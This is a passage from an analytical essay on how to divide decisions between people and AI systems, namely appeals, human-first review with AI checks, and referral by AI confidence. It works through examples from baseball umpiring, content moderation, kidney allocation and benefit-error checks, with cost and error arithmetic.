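In the United States, Major League Baseball had similar technology but chose to have umpires decide first. When a batter does not swing, the umpire decides whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an invisible area above home plate. Since 2026, the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to challenge that call, and the machine's ruling is final. A team starts with two challenges and loses one each time a challenge fails. South Korea's league, by contrast, has automated every such call since 2024 and allows no challenges, according to *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026). The umpire there hears the machine's call through an earpiece.

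*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) traces the American league's seven years of trials, which began with full automation in 2019, added challenges to human umpires' calls in 2022, and used only challenges from 2024. In the league's 2024 survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires alone, and only 8% wanted full automation. Fans were less opposed to full automation, but only 23% chose it.

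Part of the attraction of keeping a human first call was that human error is a recognised part of the game. Catchers practise "framing", moving the glove so that a borderline pitch looks like a strike, and full automation would make that skill useless. This is a good reason for a sport to keep a human first call, but it does not apply to tax, where nobody wants to preserve the skill of misleading examiners.

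*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than four million calls from the 2026 season up to 24 August and the 11 seasons before it. Players made 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games, about four per game, and won 53.6% of them. They also left many mistaken calls unchallenged. In one example from *Challenge or Pass?* (2026), the batter Starling Marte accepted a third strike that public tracking data placed outside the zone, although his team still had both challenges. The call ended the inning with two runners stranded. Saving a challenge for later can be sensible, but a limit on appeals leaves some known errors uncorrected and discourages people from testing calls they are unsure about.

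Umpires' boundary between balls and strikes also moved closer to the machine's zone than earlier trends predicted. After an overturned call, umpires briefly adjusted their decisions near the same edge of the zone, but the effect did not consistently last into the next game. Lee and colleagues do not attribute the overall shift to review alone, because the challenge system applied to every umpire at once and came with a new definition of the zone. Research by Michopoulos and colleagues in the same season, cited by Almog and colleagues, found that umpires' thresholds can shift within a game when challenges from one side put more pressure on them than challenges from the other.

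The machine's strike zone was a compromise. Wang and colleagues explain that the rulebook describes a three-dimensional box, and that an early version of the system that followed it called strikes on some curveballs that umpires had always called balls. The league replaced the box with a flat plane at the middle of the plate, to match what umpires and players were used to. It then gave umpires a reason to match their calls to the machine's.

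An AI that checks moderators' decisions could have the same effect, with less justification. If moderators learn to anticipate its queries, they will agree with it more often whether or not their decisions are improving, and it will find fewer errors because they now share its blind spots. People who never see the AI's output could audit a random sample of decisions to find out whether they are improving.

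### Cost and human skill

The most obvious objection is that having humans decide first saves no labour. In the platform example, moderators make all 1,000 first decisions and then review 78 queries, whereas under the earlier design people read only 10 appeals. A platform with millions of posts a day cannot employ enough moderators for this, and waiting for a person would leave dangerous posts up longer.

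Its defenders can reply that the extra accuracy is worth paying for when errors are serious, and that some institutions already pay people to make both the first decision and the check. In breast screening, an AI check could replace some of the second reader's work. An institution can also set the AI to flag fewer decisions, but it will then miss more errors.

In tennis, Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 per court per week in 2007. Almog and colleagues assume 625 close calls per court each week, or $80 a call. If both kinds of error were equally harmful and corrections cost nothing, review would pay for itself only if preventing an error was worth at least $1,645. An AI check of a written decision needs no cameras, so the larger expense may be paying people to settle disagreements.

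People are less likely to lose the skill the arrangement depends on when they decide first. Green notes that automating part of a job can erode the operator's abilities and make the remaining work harder. If the AI decides first, someone who hears only appeals stops practising on ordinary cases, and a new recruit may never learn what one looks like. A person who makes every first decision keeps practising and can use the checker's justified queries as feedback.

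The tennis results are somewhat reassuring because officials' overall accuracy did not fall. But the results cover less than three years of review, and the officials had trained before it existed. The baseball results cover less than one season. Neither can show what happens to someone who works with a machine checker for an entire career.

Human skill also matters less for some decisions than for others. Green would leave a decision mainly to an algorithm if it requires little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. Where discretion matters, he would keep people in charge and involve an algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps them. Line calls belong in the first group, but deciding whether someone has made a threat in a heated political argument probably doesn't, because the same words can be a joke between friends.

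For decisions that stay with people, having them decide first creates a record of their judgment before they saw the AI's output. An institution can audit a random sample of these first decisions every few months to detect any loss of skill in time to retrain its staff.

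## The case for dividing cases by difficulty

The first two views give AI either every first decision or every check. On the third view, AI should decide only the posts on which it is reliable and leave the rest to moderators, since most of the platform's 1,000 posts are easy and a few are hard. Some breast screening trials use AI to triage cases in this way.

To gain from dividing posts by difficulty, the platform has to know which are easy and which are hard. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes an earlier theoretical result that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the person and the AI generally can't combine them to beat both. If the platform knows only that its moderators are right 96% of the time and its model 94%, it can do little better than use the moderators for everything.

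### When to refer a case

The rule for referring cases compares expected losses. An expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it does. A case should go to a person when the AI's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the cost of the person's time. Let *L* be the harm from an error, *q* the probability that the AI is right, *h* the probability that the person is right, and *c* the cost of the person's time. The condition is

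*L*(1 − *q*) > *L*(1 − *h*) + *c*, which simplifies to *h* − *q* > *c*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong decision does $10 of harm in either direction and a moderator's time costs $1 per post. A post should then go to a moderator only if the moderator's chance of deciding it correctly is more than 10 percentage points higher than the AI's.

| AI's confidence | Posts | Moderator's accuracy | AI's expected loss | Moderator's expected loss plus time | Who decides |
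|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 98% | $0.10 | $1.20 | AI |
| 85% | 120 | 90% | $1.50 | $2.00 | AI |
| 60% | 80 | 85% | $4.00 | $2.50 | Moderator |

The moderator alone would make 40 errors, as in the earlier example, and the AI alone would make 58. Dividing the posts leaves 38 errors, and the moderator reads only 80 posts. The total cost, including the moderator's time, is $460, compared with $580 for the AI alone and $1,400 for the moderator alone. The moderator is also more accurate on the middle group, but not by enough to justify the time. If an error did $30 of harm, an accuracy gap of just over 3 points would justify giving the moderator the middle group too.

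The hardest cases are those where removing a post and leaving it up have about the same expected loss, and the AI's estimate in those cases may be far from 50%. If a missed threat does $90 of harm and a wrongful removal $10, the AI should remove any post with more than a 10% chance of being a threat. At exactly 10%, both choices have an expected loss of $9, so a moderator's judgement is worth most there, even though the post is probably harmless.

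### When the AI's confidence is wrong

The table assumes that the AI is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 85% of the posts to which it assigns 85% confidence. If it is right on only 70% of them, its expected loss is $3.00 per post, and the moderator should decide the middle group. But a platform relying on the stated 85% would leave those posts to the AI, which would make 36 errors where the moderator would make 12. The platform can correct this by checking a random sample of past decisions and replacing each stated confidence with the observed accuracy.

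Recalibration can't fix errors concentrated in a group of posts that the confidence score doesn't separate from the rest. Suppose 100 of the 800 easy-looking posts are in a dialect that the AI misreads, and it gets 40 of them wrong while remaining 99% confident. The 800 posts now contain 47 errors instead of 8, and the divided system makes 77 errors in total, nearly twice as many as the moderator alone. Recalibration lowers the confidence for all 800 posts to about 94%, which is correct on average. But the expected loss is then $0.59 per post, still well below the moderator's $1.20, so all 800 stay with the AI, including the 100 in the dialect.

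### Dividing cases by confidence in practice

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this approach on fact-checking. They collected judgements from people and an AI system on the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common answer. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

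The researchers then used the human answer wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, an example of complementarity, in which a combination does better than either the person or the AI alone. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

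Overall accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when raters saw the AI's search results and quotations from its sources but not its verdict. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong.

Two follow-up studies found little or no gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, on questions ranging from advanced science to spotting deception. Dividing cases by confidence added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy of 68.9%, too small a difference for the study to detect reliably. People averaged 49.9%, and the share of questions that they got right and the AI got wrong was only 8.9%. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

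*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three people with Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 items. The groups were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the group was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even with the best referral policy for each combination, picked after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Better calibration did not necessarily help to identify errors, which is the problem with the dialect posts.

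The raters in all three studies were online workers, and specialists might have added more. But the follow-ups show that even when people and AI make different mistakes, the institution still needs a signal that identifies the AI's mistakes.

### Predicting the best division

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) shows how an institution could predict the best way of dividing cases from a few measurements, without testing each one. The task was to classify statements as true or false. If a calibrated AI gives a statement probability *x* of being true, following the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers measured *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing *x*. When *V*(*x*) is lower than the AI's probability of being right, the AI should decide alone. The only other information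 they needed was how often each value of *x* occurs.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with estimates from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. People could look things up, but the AI had no internet access. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it, but they put too much weight on their own judgement. The best design therefore gave people only the statements for which the AI's estimate fell between those two values.

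The second stage tested this design and four others on new participants. The figure for AI alone is a calculation.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with a simplified estimate at one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
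| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The first-stage predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The best design also cut the average human time per statement to 20 seconds, from about 45 when people were shown every estimate.

Showing people the AI's estimate on the referred statements made no detectable difference. An earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and two co-authors reached a similar conclusion. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), recommends assigning cases to either a person or AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance, unless people can learn to use the assistance better. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers one explanation. If a person and an AI rely partly on the same evidence, the person may count it twice, so withholding a weak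 AI's answer can be better than showing it.

The best division changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues combined their measurements of people with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best design still referred a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one, and was barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. On tasks like this one, accuracy is no longer much of a reason to refer cases to people, but a platform might still do so because it wants a person to be accountable for certain decisions.

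### Whether combinations beat the better of the two

On average, people working with AI do worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis in which AI agents find experiments, extract the results and update the combined estimate as new studies appear. Its run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 results from 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results could also be compared with AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

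This is mostly evidence against having a person and an AI work together on the same task. Combinations did better when the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks, which gives the third view some support. But Vaccaro and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Dividing subtasks also isn't quite the same as dividing cases. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to what any one institution should expect. Still, it suggests that an institution should compare a proposed combination with AI alone as well as with its existing staff.

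### Deciding how to place kidneys

Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were not transplanted. Placement organisations normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while the offers continue. Departing from that order can place the kidney faster, but is unfair to the patients who lose their turn. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses whether to follow the order, depart from it or refer the kidney for review.

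Let *p* be the probability that a patient accepts the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the usual order and 0.5 to taking an easy-to-place one out of it. The expected penalty is then 1 − *p* for keeping to the order and 0.5*p* for leaving it, so keeping to the order is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

Two simple models each estimate a range for *p*, and each recommends an action only if its whole range is on one side of two-thirds. A model with a range of 92% to 94% recommends keeping to the order, but one with a range of 49% to 71% makes no recommendation because the range includes two-thirds. The system refers a kidney if neither model makes a recommendation or if they recommend different actions. Of 21,574 past kidneys, it decided 93.5% and referred 6.5%.

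A more complex model stood in for human reviewers of the referred kidneys and was right on 70%. The system kept the 14% of all kidneys for which only one of the simple models made a recommendation, and it was right on just 57% to 61% of these. The complex model would have been right on about 65% of them.

A model can identify the best action for a group of kidneys with little uncertainty and still be wrong about many of them. For one group, the range for *p*, the chance that a patient would accept a kidney within 100 offers, was 50% to 66%. The model therefore recommended departing from the offer order for the whole group, although patients would probably have accepted at least half of the kidneys within 100 offers. The system refers a kidney to a reviewer only when uncertainty about *p* could change the action. The expected-loss rule would also refer a kidney when a reviewer would improve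 the decision enough to justify the time.

### Dividing the work within a case

Sometimes only part of a case needs human judgement. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of a research paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. An AI scores all ten, and a formula selects the few that a person should also assess. The value of asking a person about an aspect depends on how much human scores vary in ways the AI's scores can't predict, and on how much that variation affects the overall rating.

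The size of the disagreement between an AI and human reviewers is a poor guide to how difficult a case is. If an AI always scores clarity one point too high, it disagrees with every reviewer, but subtracting a point from each score fixes the problem without anyone's help.

The researchers tested the formula on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Using GPT-5-mini's scores and human scores for three aspects, they predicted the average reviewer rating with a mean error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. Human scores for all ten aspects gave an error of 0.481. The three aspects the formula chose were always the support for the paper's claims, its originality and its significance.

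These results are probably optimistic because the researchers used a language model to extract the human scores from old reviews instead of recruiting reviewers. The people who wrote those reviews had also given the ratings that the method was meant to predict.

### Errors the AI makes with confidence

When cases are divided by confidence, nobody checks the AI's most confident errors unless someone appeals. Tan and colleagues note that this risk also applies to parts of a case that only the AI assesses, and that AI tends to repeat the same mistake across cases more than humans do.

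They recommend full human review of a random sample. The platform could ask moderators to read 100 of the 800 posts on which the AI was 99% confident. If that confidence is justified, the moderators should find about one error. If the AI has the dialect problem, they would find about six, five of them in the same dialect. The platform could then send every post in that dialect to a moderator. Dividing the posts saved $120 compared with using the AI alone, and the audit would cost $100, but a platform that used only AI would need audits too.

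A second AI model would be cheaper, and disagreement between models is a sensible reason to refer a case, as with the kidneys. But two models may well make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model.

Institutions can also reserve some questions for people, however confident the AI is. The formula for reviewing papers never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and his co-authors therefore recommend a fixed list of aspects that a person always assesses. Including ethics added one question per paper and barely changed prediction accuracy. A platform could send every apparent threat against an election candidate to a moderator.

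### People who see only hard cases

A moderator who reads only the 80 hardest posts may lose a sense of what ordinary ones look like. If half the posts in the queue break the rules, compared with one in ten on the whole platform, the moderator may start to expect violations and remove too much. Constantly reading nasty posts could instead make a moderately nasty one seem acceptable.

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Individual raters' average accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, although the rounds in between used only the 611 sentences on which the AI was less confident. Not everyone took part in every round, and nobody worked for more than three hours in one, so the study can't show how years of hard cases would affect a moderator. By the last round, the AI's evidence no longer helped,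 and showing raters its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An institution would therefore need to keep measuring its staff's accuracy and which kinds of help improve it.

The platform could also put ordinary cases back in the queue by mixing the 100 audited posts with the 80 referred ones, without telling the moderator which are which. More than half of the queue would then be ordinary posts, and the moderator's decisions would double as the audit. If the platform cannot spare the time for this, it can at least tell moderators how the queue differs from the whole caseload. Agarwal and colleagues did this in one of their designs, telling participants that 57% of the referred statements were true, compared with 65% of all statements.

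## One caseload under the three arrangements

This section applies all three arrangements to the same caseload so that the comparison is fair. The caseload is invented, with round numbers that are easy to check.

A platform has to decide on 1,000,000 posts, and 5% of them (50,000) break its rules. The AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Moderators making first decisions have a sensitivity of 80% and the same specificity. Reviewers, who take a second look at selected posts, are right 90% of the time on both rule-breaking and harmless posts.

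Working alone, the AI misses 5,000 violations and removes 19,000 harmless posts, a total of 24,000 errors. Moderators working alone miss 10,000 violations and also remove 19,000 harmless posts, a total of 29,000 errors.

### The three results

If the AI decides first, it removes 64,000 posts, 45,000 of them correctly. Suppose users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the correct ones, which makes 3,800 + 2,250 = 6,050 appeals. Reviewers restore 3,420 harmless posts and, by mistake, 225 that break the rules. This reduces the number of errors from 24,000 to 20,805, of which 15,580 are wrongful removals and 5,225 are missed cases.

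If moderators decide first, they read all 1,000,000 posts, and the AI then judges every post. The table shows how often the two agree if their errors are independent, meaning that each is equally likely to misjudge a post whether or not the other does.

| | Both right | Only moderator right | Only AI right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 36,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 912,380 | 18,620 | 18,620 | 380 |

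The moderator and the AI disagree on 50,240 posts. Reviewers settle these and get 5,024 wrong. Both the moderator and the AI get another 1,380 posts wrong, which brings the total to 6,404 errors after 1,050,240 human reads.

Under the third view, the AI sends its 100,000 least certain posts to reviewers. If these posts contain 80% of its errors, or 19,200, the other 4,800 go uncorrected because nobody reviews them. Reviewers get 10,000 of the referred posts wrong, so 14,800 errors remain.

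| Arrangement | Human reads | Errors left | Errors removed per 1,000 reads, compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 24,000 | – |
| AI first, humans hear appeals | 6,050 | 20,805 | 528 |
| Cases divided by difficulty | 100,000 | 14,800 | 92 |
| Humans first, AI checks all | 1,050,240 | 6,404 | 17 |

The best option depends on how many reads it is worth doing to avoid one error. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, appeals are worth having once avoiding an error is worth more than about 1.9 reads. Dividing the cases becomes the best of the four options at about 16 reads per error, and having humans decide first becomes the best at about 113. People who disagree about where AI belongs may be thinking of different kinds of decisions.

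### The general formulas

Let *E* be the number of errors the AI makes when it decides alone, *W* the number of its wrongful removals and *T* the number of its rightful removals. A share *a* of wrongly treated users appeal, as does a share *b* of rightly treated users. Reviewers are right with probability *r*. Moderators make *F* errors in *N* first decisions, and the AI also makes *C* of those errors. In the divided arrangement, *K* posts are referred, and they include a share *g* of the AI's errors.

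| Arrangement | Human reads | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, humans hear appeals | *aW* + *bT* | *E* − *raW* + (1 − *r*)*bT* |
| Humans first, AI checks all | *N* + *D*, where *D* = *E* + *F* − 2*C* | *C* + (1 − *r*)*D* |
| Cases divided by difficulty | *K* | (1 − *g*)*E* + (1 − *r*)*K* |

A team of *P* reviewers can do *Ph*/*t* reads a year, where *h* is the hours each spends reviewing in a year and *t* is the hours per read. At five minutes a read and 1,500 hours a year, one person can do 18,000 reads. At that rate, the appeals would take a third of one person's year, the referred posts would need between five and six people, and the humans-first arrangement would need 58.

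The result for divided cases depends heavily on *g*. If the 100,000 referred posts contained only 40% of the AI's errors, 24,400 errors would remain, which is worse than leaving everything to the AI.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Reviewers reverse 3,645 of the 6,050 removals that users appeal, an overturn rate of 60%. But only 19,000 of the 64,000 removals, or 30%, are wrongful. The overturn rate is twice as high because wronged users are four times as likely to appeal. The overturn rate also excludes the 5,000 missed cases. The next table changes only the appeal rates.

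| Wrongly treated users who appeal | Rightly treated users who appeal | Appeals | Overturn rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3,200 | 34% | 23,370 |
| 20% | 5% | 6,050 | 60% | 20,805 |
| 50% | 5% | 11,750 | 75% | 15,675 |
| 100% | 5% | 21,250 | 82% | 7,125 |
| 100% | 100% | 64,000 | 34% | 11,400 |

The AI makes the same 24,000 errors in every row, yet the overturn rate ranges from 34% to 82%. In the first four rows, it rises as more wronged users come forward and the results improve. A manager could therefore mistake an improvement for a worsening model.

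If everyone appeals, reviewers check every removal. They correct more errors than in the divided arrangement while reading fewer posts, because wrongful decisions are more common among removals than among the referred posts. However, 9,500 of the 11,400 remaining errors are missed violations, including 4,500 that reviewers restored by mistake.

In US health insurance, an overturn rate can be compared with the results of a random sample. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's own health insurance for older people, and often require doctors to get approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The HHS Office of Inspector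 General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) uses a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and estimates that 13% of refusals were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules.

The two figures don't cover exactly the same refusals, and an appeal can succeed because the doctor supplies a document missing from the original request. Even so, using the overturn rate as an estimate of the error rate would have been wrong by a factor of about six. In the inspectors' sample, insurers reversed every wrongful refusal that was appealed. But only 3% of all refusals were both wrongful and reversed within three months, so most wrongful refusals still stood.

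The design of the appeal can also affect the overturn rate. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Medicare Advantage had the highest overturn rate but refused the smallest share of standard requests. When one of its insurers upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspectors have suggested this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully.

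*Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, part of a curriculum from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, warns that appealed cases often differ from the whole caseload, which biases quality estimates based on them.

### What random audits would find

If the platform used its 6,050 reviews on a random sample of all posts, it would come across only about 145 errors (115 wrongful removals and 30 missed cases), compared with 3,800 in the appeals.

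But an auditor who was always right would find an error rate of about 2.4%, give or take roughly 0.4 percentage points, and could distinguish wrongful removals from missed cases.

Auditors who are right only 90% of the time would make the error rate look much too high. They would recognise 131 of the 145 errors but also object to about 590 of the 5,905 correct decisions, giving an apparent error rate of 12%. If *m* is the measured rate and *r* is the auditors' accuracy, the true rate is (*m* − (1 − *r*))/(2*r* − 1), which corrects 12% to 2.4%. But if the platform believed its auditors were 91% accurate, the same formula would give 3.6%. Auditing rare errors therefore requires more careful reviewers than hearing appeals does, or several opinions on each post.

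### Letting either reader act, or requiring both

Under the humans-first arrangement, paid reviewers settle 50,240 disagreements. It would be cheaper to apply a fixed rule, such as removing a post if either the moderator or the AI objects, or only if both do.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) analyzes how such rules affect errors. It considers two fallible screeners who decide which projects an economy should undertake. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either screener accepts it. In a hierarchy, both must accept it. If each screener accepts a given project with probability *p*, independently of the other, the project's chance of going ahead is *p*(2 − *p*) in a polyarchy and *p*² in a hierarchy.

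The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the chance that the project gets one acceptance and one rejection. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, and the choice depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth having on average. For the platform, removing a post corresponds to accepting a project.

| Rule | Missed cases | Wrongful removals | All errors | Human reads |
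|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either may remove | 1,000 | 37,620 | 38,620 | 936,000 |
| Both must agree to remove | 14,000 | 380 | 14,380 | 64,000 |
| Reviewers settle disagreements | 2,300 | 4,104 | 6,404 | 1,050,240 |

The moderator and the AI disagree on 13,000 posts that break the rules and 37,240 that are harmless. Letting either one remove a post is therefore better than requiring both to agree only if missing a post that breaks the rules does more than 2.9 times as much harm as removing a harmless one.

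The first two rows assume that the AI goes first. If both must agree to remove a post, a moderator has to read only the 64,000 posts that the AI flags for removal. If either may remove a post, the moderator has to read the 936,000 that the AI left up. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) stressed this kind of saving. A hierarchy and a committee that requires unanimity accept the same projects, but the hierarchy costs less to run because its upper level never sees what the lower level rejected.

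They also gave a general formula for a committee of *n* equally able members that accepts a project if at least *k* of them do. The chance of acceptance is the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*)*p*^*j*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*. A polyarchy of two has *k* = 1, and a hierarchy of two has *k* = 2. Arbitration amounts to a majority of three in which the third member votes only if the first two disagree.

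The earlier paper raises the question of where to put the more accurate screener. Putting it at the lower level improves everything the upper level receives, but costs more because the lower level sees every project. AI weakens that trade-off because screening an extra post with AI costs very little. This favours giving the AI the first pass, provided it is at least as accurate as the people it replaces.

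Screeners may also behave differently once they know their role in the system. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, screeners in a polyarchy set a higher standard for acceptance because nobody will recheck what they accept. Tennis officials adapted to review in a similar way, changing their line calls after Hawk-Eye arrived. A platform should therefore not expect the accuracy rates above to stay the same if it changes the rule.

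### When people and AI make the same mistakes

The figure of 6,404 assumes that the moderator and the AI make errors independently. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the humans-first formula reduces to 5,300 + 0.8*C*, so for every ten additional errors the moderator and the AI share, eight more go uncorrected.

| Share of the AI's errors that moderators also make | Disagreements | Errors left |
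|---|---|---|
| 6% (independent) | 50,240 | 6,404 |
| 25% | 41,000 | 10,100 |
| 50% | 29,000 | 14,900 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 24,500 |

If moderators share 50% of the AI's errors, their million first decisions achieve about as much as the 100,000 referrals did. If they share all of them, the whole arrangement is slightly worse than the AI alone. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. If that correlation applied here, moderators would share nearly half of the AI's errors.

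*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same arrangement: a person and an AI judge independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. If each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *pq*(1 − *p*). If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the arrangement is right 92.8% of the time, more often than either alone. If people are right only 70% of the time, the figure falls to 86.8%, below the AI's 90%.

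They then tested the method on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It beat a majority vote of three people on all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the AI alone beat the method on every dataset. People and AI agreed more often than their accuracy alone would predict, and the theory also predicted that the AI alone would do better at those levels of agreement and accuracy.

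So an AI is a good replacement for the second of two human readers, which is a weaker claim than saying people should decide first. In the invented caseload, replacing the AI with another moderator would nearly double the number of reads, to 2,053,240, and leave 7,704 errors.

Both readers make some of the same errors because neither has the necessary facts. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on decisions about SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A caseworker decides what a household should receive, then an AI compares the decision with the documents on file and flags discrepancies for a reviewer. The AI could spot a mistyped wage, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

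A new federal law will make states pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. In the simulation, 27 states (counting Washington, DC) started at or above 6%. Reviewing the cases the AI flagged brought 19 of those states below 6%. That number ranged from 14 to 27 when Chohlas-Wood changed which kinds of error the AI could detect. Adding ordinary checks of unflagged cases, riskiest first, brought 26 states below 6%. The AI's accuracy is again an assumption, because no AI examined real files, but the simulation suggests keeping some human checks on cases the AI doesn't flag.

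### When reviewers have less time

So far, reviewers have been right 90% of the time, however many posts they read. In the next table, their accuracy is lower and everything else is the same, so errors are still independent. The AI alone makes 24,000 errors.

| Reviewers' accuracy | Errors left: AI first, appeals | Errors left: humans first, AI checks | Errors left: divided by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
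| 90% | 20,805 | 6,404 | 14,800 |
| 80% | 21,410 | 11,428 | 24,800 |
| 70% | 22,015 | 16,452 | 34,800 |
| 60% | 22,620 | 21,476 | 44,800 |

The divided arrangement deteriorates fastest. Reviewing a group of posts reduces errors only if reviewers are right more often than the AI was on that group. The AI was right on 37% of the appealed posts and 55% of the disputed ones, so even mediocre reviewers improve on it. But it was right on 81% of the referred posts, even though it was uncertain about them, so reviewers who are right 80% of the time introduce slightly more errors than they correct.

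This affects how a platform should respond when its caseload grows and its staff doesn't. Suppose the caseload doubles. If reviewers cover all 200,000 referred posts, they have two and a half minutes per post instead of five, their accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, and they remove 2,400 errors. If they instead spend five minutes on each post in a random half and leave the rest to the AI, they remove 9,200.

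With appeals, hurrying is better, because reviewers remove 5,422 errors if they rush through all 12,100 appeals, compared with 3,195 if they hear half of them properly. In general, errors removed per hour are (*r* − *q*)/*t*, where *q* is now the AI's accuracy on the posts under review and *t* is the time per post in hours. Reviewers should speed up only as long as this figure rises. But hurrying also means that more appellants who are in the right lose their case.

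Better information can also save time. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer needs five minutes to check a specific AI flag and corrects 80% of the real errors, but needs ten minutes to search a whole category, such as earned income, and succeeds half the time. If four in five flags point to real errors, an hour spent on flags corrects 7.7 errors. An hour of searching corrects errors in three categories if every category contains one, and in fewer otherwise. In the 25 states where both methods reached the target, searching the riskiest cases without AI flags typically cost about seven times as much as combining the two.

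### The facts behind the disagreement

Supporters of the three views could accept all this arithmetic and still disagree, because they have different expectations about four matters of fact.

Who appeals may depend on money as well as merit. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examined property tax assessments in Cook County, Illinois, where owners appealed about 13% of the time. When one property was assessed at 2.7 times the value of another, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, after appealing, 23 points more likely to win a reduction. The average success rate was 50%. The assessor may have overvalued expensive homes more often, or their owners may have had better help.

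People also disagree about which errors go undetected and how much harm those errors do. Even if every user appealed and every reviewer were perfect, the AI's 5,000 missed violations would remain. The other two arrangements also fail to catch some errors, including those that people and AI both make and those that the AI makes with confidence.

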